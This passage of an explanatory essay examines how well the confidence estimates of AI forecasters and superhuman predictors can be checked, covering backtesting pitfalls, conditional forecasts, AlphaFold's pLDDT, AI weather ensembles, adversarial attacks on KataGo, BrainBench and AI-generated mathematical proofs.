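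Checking forecasts of rare events takes far more resolved claims. With the same error rates, telling a true 1% from a true 2% takes about 800, telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 1,600, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,000. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of the largest AI-caused disasters by 2030 below 0.5%. A user would need about 1,600 comparable, independent claims to tell whether "0.5%" from such a system could really mean 1%. A hundred questions about the same war provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, because their outcomes are related.

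ForecastBench might supply enough data to check the calibration of some AI entries. Dominus counts up to 3,076 resolved market questions for a single entry, and about half of all the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The forecasts are public, so anyone can draw a calibration curve from them. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, which is too few for a calibration curve.

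### Testing on events that have already happened

In backtesting, a researcher could give a model only the information available in 2024, ask it about 2025, and score its answers the same day. Forecasting companies use this method heavily because they can rerun a model on the same questions without it remembering the outcomes, which they can't do with a person.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that backtesting has made some claims about AI forecasting look better supported than they are. One group of problems is leakage, where the model gets information from after the forecast date. It may have read about the event in training. Even if it hasn't, a search limited to articles from before the forecast date may return one that an editor later updated, or a page with newer headlines in the sidebar.

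The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2024 wrote 100 questions about whether various events would happen by 2040, and each event has a 3% chance of happening in any given year. The right forecast for each is about 39%. By 2026, about six of the events have happened and the other 94 questions are still open. If a researcher tests a model on only the resolved questions, every answer is yes. A forecaster who said 39% looks 61 points underconfident, and one who says 100% to everything looks perfect.

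The same thing can happen in a live contest that scores questions as they resolve. The remedy is to wait for the deadline, in this case 2040.

Paleka and colleagues also worry that results on a backtest may not carry over to real forecasting. One reason this could happen is repeated testing on the same questions. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a prompt on the same 100 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 78 or 79% by luck. Versions of one bot make many of the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the developer would still be choosing partly on luck.

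Metaculus says in *AI forecasting in 2026* that it doesn't yet regard backtests as conclusive evidence that any bot equals superforecasters. Most of the results above avoid the problems with backtests because the forecasters made their forecasts before the events. The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, although it controlled for what the model could already have known.

### Longer horizons

The contests mostly test forecasts over weeks or months. ForecastBench includes questions about more distant dates, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons.

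Some evidence suggests that people's forecasting skill declines as events get further away, but from a higher level for some people than for others. The *Economist* article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This measure of discrimination doesn't show how well calibrated either group was.

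In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers chose both subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The different results suggest that long-range forecasting shouldn't be treated as one skill.

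A more recent record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so the results don't show which group to believe about the distant risks. Even a clear difference between the groups would have helped only if skill at forecasting three years ahead carries over to forecasting eighty years ahead.

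Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the company Mantic, told the *Economist* that human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that span years, but the article notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

A model trained only on old text could provide a record of long-range forecasts sooner. If all its training text dated from before 1990, researchers could ask it about 2015 and score the answers today. They would have to exclude all later text, including modern introductions to old books. They would also have to choose questions without using hindsight, since someone who knows that the Soviet Union broke up is more likely to ask whether it would do so by 1995. Asking the same question about every country in a 1989 atlas would avoid this bias.

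Even a clean result would apply to current models only under two assumptions. Such a model would have to make errors similar to a current model's, despite training on much less text. The years after 1990 would also have to be about as predictable as the years after 2026.

Sources disagree about how much can be predicted. The *Economist* article compares world events with the weather, which becomes random about 15 days ahead because small disturbances grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is more hopeful, and gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans instead of levelling off near them. It notes that Metaculus's Pros beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the margin by which prediction markets beat the same baseline in sports.

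If Astral Codex Ten is right, AI systems could soon make forecasts that are better than those of the best human forecasters and very different from them. Users would then have no human benchmark for the long-range forecasts. If the pessimists are right, a good forecaster's predictions about 2040 should mostly stay close to historical averages, and users would have reason to be suspicious of predictions that confidently depart from them.

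### What would happen if

Many of the most useful forecasts are conditional. A government might want to know how likely a recession is if it raises a tax and if it doesn't. Alexander writes that the AI systems that did badly on such questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional forecast. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark was due within months.

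Conditional forecasts yield less data because auditors can score them only if their conditions come true. If each condition has a 10% chance, the auditor in the earlier calculation would need about 1,500 claims to get 150 that can be scored. Those that can be scored may also be unrepresentative, since they will tend to be the ones with likely conditions. Suppose a system gives a 12% chance of recession with the tax and 8% without it. Whichever policy the government chooses, auditors can check only one of these forecasts against an outcome, so they can't score the 4-point difference that the government asked for.

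A further problem is that the conditional answer may be correct and still mislead. Alexander's example is an election during a bad economy. Voters blame the party in power, the opposition wins, and the economy stays bad. To put numbers on it, suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election:

| Economy now | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins |
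|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 20% | 10% |

If the opposition wins, the chance of a bad economy next year is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. If it loses, the chance is 22%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and outcomes over many elections would confirm them. But in this example the election result has no effect on the economy. A voter who read the 36-point gap as the effect of electing the opposition would be wrong, and no number of resolved conditional forecasts would reveal the mistake.

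The remedy is to ask separately about each starting situation. Whoever wins, the chance is 70% in a bad economy and 10% in a good one, so the gap disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. If the system leaves out an important factor, the gap returns and still looks like an effect of who wins.

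The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and replay from the same point as many times as they like. They can then see what the decision caused, which nobody can do with an election. Alexander reported no results as of November 2026.

Researchers could also use a game to test a single forecast more thoroughly than one outcome allows. If a system gives a 7% chance that a city will fall within fifty turns, they can replay those turns 1,000 times. If 7% is right, the city should fall in about 70 replays, give or take 16, so researchers could tell 7% from 10% without pooling the forecast with others.

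It is unclear how far this applies outside the game. Alexander expects the real world to be harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, but he sees no obvious reason for the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts to differ between the two. Similar gaps are plausible if the systems fail because they misunderstand causal questions, but less so if they fail because they don't know what drives an economy, since an economy has no written rules like *Freeciv*'s.

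### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which he counts as a miss. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

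Even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, so such events count against a forecaster only if they happen too often. If twenty events are independent and each has a 5% chance, five or more will happen only about 0.3% of the time. But the events in AI forecasts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of unusually fast progress, which would give each of the twenty events a 40% chance. Otherwise, each has a chance of about 1%. The 5% forecasts are all still correct, but five or more of the events now happen about 9% of the time.

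One surprising year is therefore weaker evidence than a list of its surprises suggests. Several surprising years in a row, all in the same direction, are harder to excuse, because the forecasters could have learned from the first. According to Alexander, some experts still don't accept that there is a problem. A list of failures also leaves out the forecasts that didn't underestimate progress. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament* gave a 19% chance that a bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025, and no bot did.

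AI forecasting seems to have improved slightly sooner than projected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Metaculus estimates that good tools and prompts are worth about nine months of progress, which implies that the best bots would match the Pros in autumn 2026. In spring 2026, the gap between the best bots and the Pros was already within the margin of error.

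An error about AI progress can spread into forecasts that don't mention AI. Suppose a system thinks the rate of colds has a 20% chance of halving by 2040 if AI greatly speeds up medical research and a 5.5% chance if it doesn't. If the system puts the chance of such a speed-up at 10%, its forecast for colds halving will be about 7%. If the right figure for the speed-up is 40%, the forecast should be about 11%. A good record on elections and quarterly car deliveries wouldn't reveal this error, because a speed-up in medical research would hardly affect either.

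## Superhuman predictors whose confidence was later checked

Bots in forecasting tournaments have only recently matched the best human forecasters. In a few other fields, AI systems have far surpassed people, who couldn't judge the systems' confidence estimates when they were made. Experiments, observed weather, hostile opponents and proof checkers have since tested some of these systems.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

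A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the residues. Biologists can't tell by looking whether a prediction is right, so they often have to check it by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them.

AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT. It predicts another score, the LDDT, which nobody can compute without the true structure. To compute the LDDT, one takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the true structure and finds the share whose distance the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The LDDT is the average of these four shares. If they are 70%, 85%, 95% and 98%, the LDDT is 87.

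As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, one part of the network learns to predict the LDDT by comparison with known crystal structures. A pLDDT of 87 is therefore a predicted LDDT of 87, not an 87% chance that the residue is in the right place. The score is calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 87 have an average LDDT of 87. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* tested this on 10,215 recent protein chains held out of training and reported good calibration. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* also found that the score reliably predicted accuracy on structures newer than the training data.

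Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 experimental structures. They chose those with the best X-ray results from a set of fairly difficult structures dating from December 2021 to May 2022. They laid each prediction over the experimental structure and measured the distance between matching atoms in the protein's backbone. The last row of the table gives the same measurement for pairs of experimental structures of one protein in different crystals.

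| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors were clearly smaller where confidence was higher. But one in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was more than 2 Å off. That is twice the share that differ by this much between two crystals of the same protein, so natural flexibility probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

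This doesn't show that the pLDDT is miscalibrated, because it measures only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* stresses. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold gets each half right but the angle between them wrong. Nearly all the short distances are correct, so a pLDDT of 95 could be accurate for most residues. Yet aligning the first half with the true structure might leave the second half 10 Å away, so a high pLDDT doesn't show that the overall shape is right. Terwilliger and colleagues found a milder version of this error. Distances between nearby atoms were typically off by about 0.1 Å, and distances between atoms 50 Å apart by 0.7 Å. They consider their results consistent with DeepMind's own error estimates.

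They also examined side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone. Where the pLDDT was at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published structure and 7% clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Among 733 residues that the original publications had singled out for discussion, 7% conflicted with the data, so AlphaFold did no better on these residues.

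The sample was easier for AlphaFold than proteins in general. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, was above 90 for 86% of residues in the sample, compared with 36% of residues in human proteins. AlphaFold does at least give the rest lower scores. Many low-scoring regions are probably disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape and so no single correct position. X-ray experiments often can't reveal these regions, so low scores there are hard to check.

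Some proteins switch between two stable folds, and a single predicted structure can match only one of them. The pLDDT score cannot express a 60% chance of one fold and a 40% chance of the other. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter reported in 2022 that AlphaFold2's predictions nearly always matched just one of the two known folds, often with fairly high confidence. Terwilliger and colleagues describe a related failure, where two copies of a protein exchange segments but AlphaFold predicted a compact single chain. AlphaFold2 also does not account for the small molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. If the shape depends on them, the question "what shape is this protein?" is incomplete unless it specifies which molecules are bound.

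AlphaFold 3 gives a pLDDT score for each atom and a pTM score for the whole structure. *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex*, which used both, explains that a pTM above 0.5 means the overall prediction might resemble the true structure. The error rates in the table are for AlphaFold2 and may not hold for AlphaFold 3's scores.

### Weather forecasts that come in fifties

Weather centres express uncertainty by running an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long done this with a model of atmospheric physics, and AI systems now do it faster and, by most measures, better.

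*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI ensemble trained at Google DeepMind on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018. The model starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from that state until it reaches 15 days. Different noise gives a different forecast. In tests on 2019, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

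To check an ensemble's confidence, forecasters compare how much its members disagree with how wrong their average turns out to be:

spread-skill ratio = typical spread of the members ÷ typical error of their average

If the members of an ensemble usually scatter by 1.5°C around their average, and that average usually misses by 2°C, the ratio of spread to error is 0.75 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means it is underconfident. Another check is to count how often the actual weather falls outside the ensemble's range. In a calibrated ensemble of 50, the actual temperature should be higher than every member's forecast about once in 51 times.

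GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1. For comparison, Price and colleagues built an ensemble from GraphCast, an AI model trained to give only a single best forecast, by varying its starting conditions. That ensemble was consistently overconfident. Training GraphCast to forecast well apparently wasn't enough to make its ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable.

GenCast was trained only on single 12-hour steps, yet its confidence remained reliable over 15-day forecasts. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for ECMWF's AI ensemble, which was trained on forecasts of up to three days and tested on forecasts of up to 46 days. The ensemble's spread matched its error well at every lead time for the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large tropical weather pattern.

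Calibration can therefore carry over to longer horizons than those a system was trained on. It probably does so here because the atmosphere follows the same physical laws on day 12 as on day 1, so a model that predicts each step and its uncertainty correctly can chain the steps together. A forecast of colds in 2040 could also proceed year by year, but the rules may change before then, for example if someone invents a new kind of vaccine.

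The ECMWF system is trained on a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities. The rule in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "above 20°C" and "above 21°C". The system was still underconfident for some variables. Lang and colleagues think the likely cause is the starting conditions, which they borrowed from the physics ensemble. These include extra variation that makes the physics ensemble more reliable, but the AI model makes smaller errors and probably doesn't need it. Early tests with less variation gave better calibration.

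AIFS ENS has run alongside the physics ensemble since 1 July 2025, producing 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says that it beats the physics ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability. But ECMWF found the physics ensemble more skilful at forecasting wind speed near the ground when it checked both against weather stations.

### Record heat

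In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI forecasts remain reliable when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Using temperatures over land in 2022, they counted a record whenever a place was hotter than it had been at that time of day and year between 1979 and 2017. They divided the number of records by the number that the forecast probabilities implied. For forecasts three days ahead, the ratio was 1.48 for the physics ensemble, meaning that 148 records occurred for every 100 its probabilities implied. The ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, a newer Google system, and about 0.95 for a system based on GenCast.

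Between 39% and 45% of records were also hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. During the heatwave of July 2022, every member of the physics forecast for London made three and a half days ahead was too cool. Even with a perfect ensemble, more than one record in 51 would be hotter than every member, because records tend to be days that turned out hotter than expected.

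A standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble cut the share of records it missed to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI systems. But only 72 records occurred for every 100 the corrected forecasts implied. A forecaster can catch more extremes just by widening the forecasts, so a low miss rate isn't evidence of calibration.

These findings seem to contradict a 2026 assessment of record-breaking weather by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI models underestimated both how often places broke records and by how much. That assessment used models that give a single forecast and learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C, such a model predicts 39°C and misses the possible record, while a good ensemble gives a 50% chance of one. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*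 (2026) likewise finds that the ranking of single-forecast models depends heavily on the scoring method. Physics models usually score better when only extremes that happened count, but AI models usually score better when the method penalizes false alarms more than misses.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on 2022 events that broke records by larger and larger margins. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

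The two papers disagree about the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. The papers define a record differently and treat different datasets as the truth, though both datasets are reconstructions that combine measurements with a physics model. Van Velthoven and colleagues also rescored older single forecasts and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. Even for the weather, then, judgments about calibration in the extremes depend partly on the choice of reference dataset.

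Calibration at low probabilities matters because people often have to act on them. If preparing for a cyclone costs one hundredth of what an unprepared town would lose, the town should prepare whenever the chance is above 1%. Price and colleagues estimate that GenCast was about twice as valuable as the physics ensemble for such a decision five days ahead. But an ensemble of 50 forecasts can't give a probability between zero and 2%, so the town would prepare whenever at least one member showed a cyclone.

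### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person. It plays against itself to learn how to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and it uses these estimates to choose moves. People can't check most of the estimates by studying the board, though they can see who wins the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They didn't play Go well in general, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same method worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

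KataGo picks the moves that its estimates and search favour, so when it repeatedly chooses a losing move over a better one, it must be overrating the positions that follow. Because the error is in the judgment behind the move, KataGo's confidence would be a poor warning of it.

A test on ordinary games could easily miss this weakness. If it affects one position in a million, an auditor who checks 10,000 random positions has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but an opponent who knows how to create such positions can produce one in almost every game. Similarly, the search for contradictions in a chess engine found many more than random sampling did. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

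### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 recent summaries of neuroscience papers. Each question pairs a real summary with a version whose result has been changed, and the test-taker has to choose the real one. Language models, all now old, averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for the 171 human experts. Answers from the experts who rated themselves most expert on a question were only 66.2% correct.

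The researchers measured each version's perplexity rather than asking the models for a probability. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the words in a text. They took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer and the size of the difference as its confidence. For example, if the two versions had perplexities of 1.46 and 2.17, the model's answer would be the first, with a difference of 0.71.

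All the models were right more often when the difference was larger. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is discrimination in the terms used here, because a difference of 0.71 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The result is still encouraging because the models' token probabilities separated better guesses from worse ones, even though the models had no training in expressing confidence on this task.

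People would have struggled to judge the models' confidence from their own sense of difficulty. The difficulty of questions correlated at 0.75 between models, but at only 0.15 between models and the experts.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did well on BrainBench. This suggests that their success doesn't depend on processing text as people do, but the paper isn't an independent replication of the result about confidence.

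BrainBench also treats each paper's reported result as the right answer. Some of those results may not replicate, and a model that correctly doubted one of them would lose a point. The high scores therefore show that the models can predict published neuroscience findings, which are usually but not always true.

### Mathematics without a stated confidence

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Two weeks later, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. This resembles the earlier example of a long proof that no mathematician can follow, except that here specialists could form a view on whether the proof was correct.

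On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from a model it hasn't released. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that mathematicians still have to assess the results. It also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until other people can use the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which is a separate question from whether they are correct.

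Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* lists what came with the manuscripts, including summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing cost and the number of problems attempted, but mentions no probability that each proof is correct. Such probabilities would be useful for the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solved 350 of its 4,000 problems, and whatever screening was used let through 1% of the 3,650 failures. About 37 of the 387 published results would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten. If the screening let through only 0.1%, about one in a hundred would be wrong.

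A Lean proof largely removes the need for a probability. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a fault or the proof relies on an unnoticed extra assumption. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. For example, if its conditions can never all hold at once, a flawless proof may prove nothing about the original problem. A proof that nobody has yet managed to write in Lean may still be correct.

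Lean can't establish that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions already in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A system could be well calibrated about whether its proofs are correct but badly about whether the results are new.

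The 722 manuscripts could be used to test the model's confidence on work that few people can judge. OpenAI could ask the model for the probability that each unchecked proof is correct, publish those probabilities, and then have a random sample of the proofs translated into Lean or reviewed by specialists. By the earlier calculation, telling 95% reliability from 90% takes about 150 independent claims. Proofs in the same group of results may share an error, so the test might need most of the manuscripts.

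### What the successes had in common

AlphaFold and the weather ensembles gave the best-calibrated confidence, and both were trained on enormous numbers of known answers to the same kind of question. The BrainBench models had no such training and produced only a ranking. These cases differ in too many other ways to prove that training made the difference. GenCast and GraphCast are a fairer comparison because both are AI weather models trained on the same kind of historical data. GenCast, which learned to predict the range of possible outcomes, was well calibrated, while GraphCast, which learned to give a single best forecast, was overconfident.

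A large amount of feedback isn't enough by itself to make a predictor's confidence reliable. KataGo had the results of a vast number of games, but few of them can have included the positions that its exploiters create. Record heat in one place can be familiar to a global weather model, because a temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Seville, and the model has learned from both. Heat beyond anything recorded anywhere would be a harder test.

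People can also produce unusual inputs without an adversary, by searching for answers that a system is confident about. Suppose a laboratory designs 10,000 new proteins, of which 100 would fold as intended. AlphaFold gives high confidence to 90 of those 100 and to 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 288 high-confidence designs, or 31%, would fold as intended, even if high confidence had been right 90% of the time on natural proteins. Someone who asks an AI system to rate a thousand plans for halving the number of colds, then picks the plan it rates most likely to succeed, would face the same problem.

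All of these cases come from fields where somebody could eventually check the answers, which probably makes AI confidence look more reliable than it is elsewhere. Crystal structures and weather records supplied both the training data and the tests. Where no such records exist, developers can't train a system's confidence in the same way, and researchers can't measure how much less reliable that confidence is as a result.

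The known failures also come only from cases where people could check the outcome. People learned about KataGo's weakness because a game of Go ends within hours and has a clear winner. A similar weakness in a system's forecasts for 2040 could go unnoticed until then.
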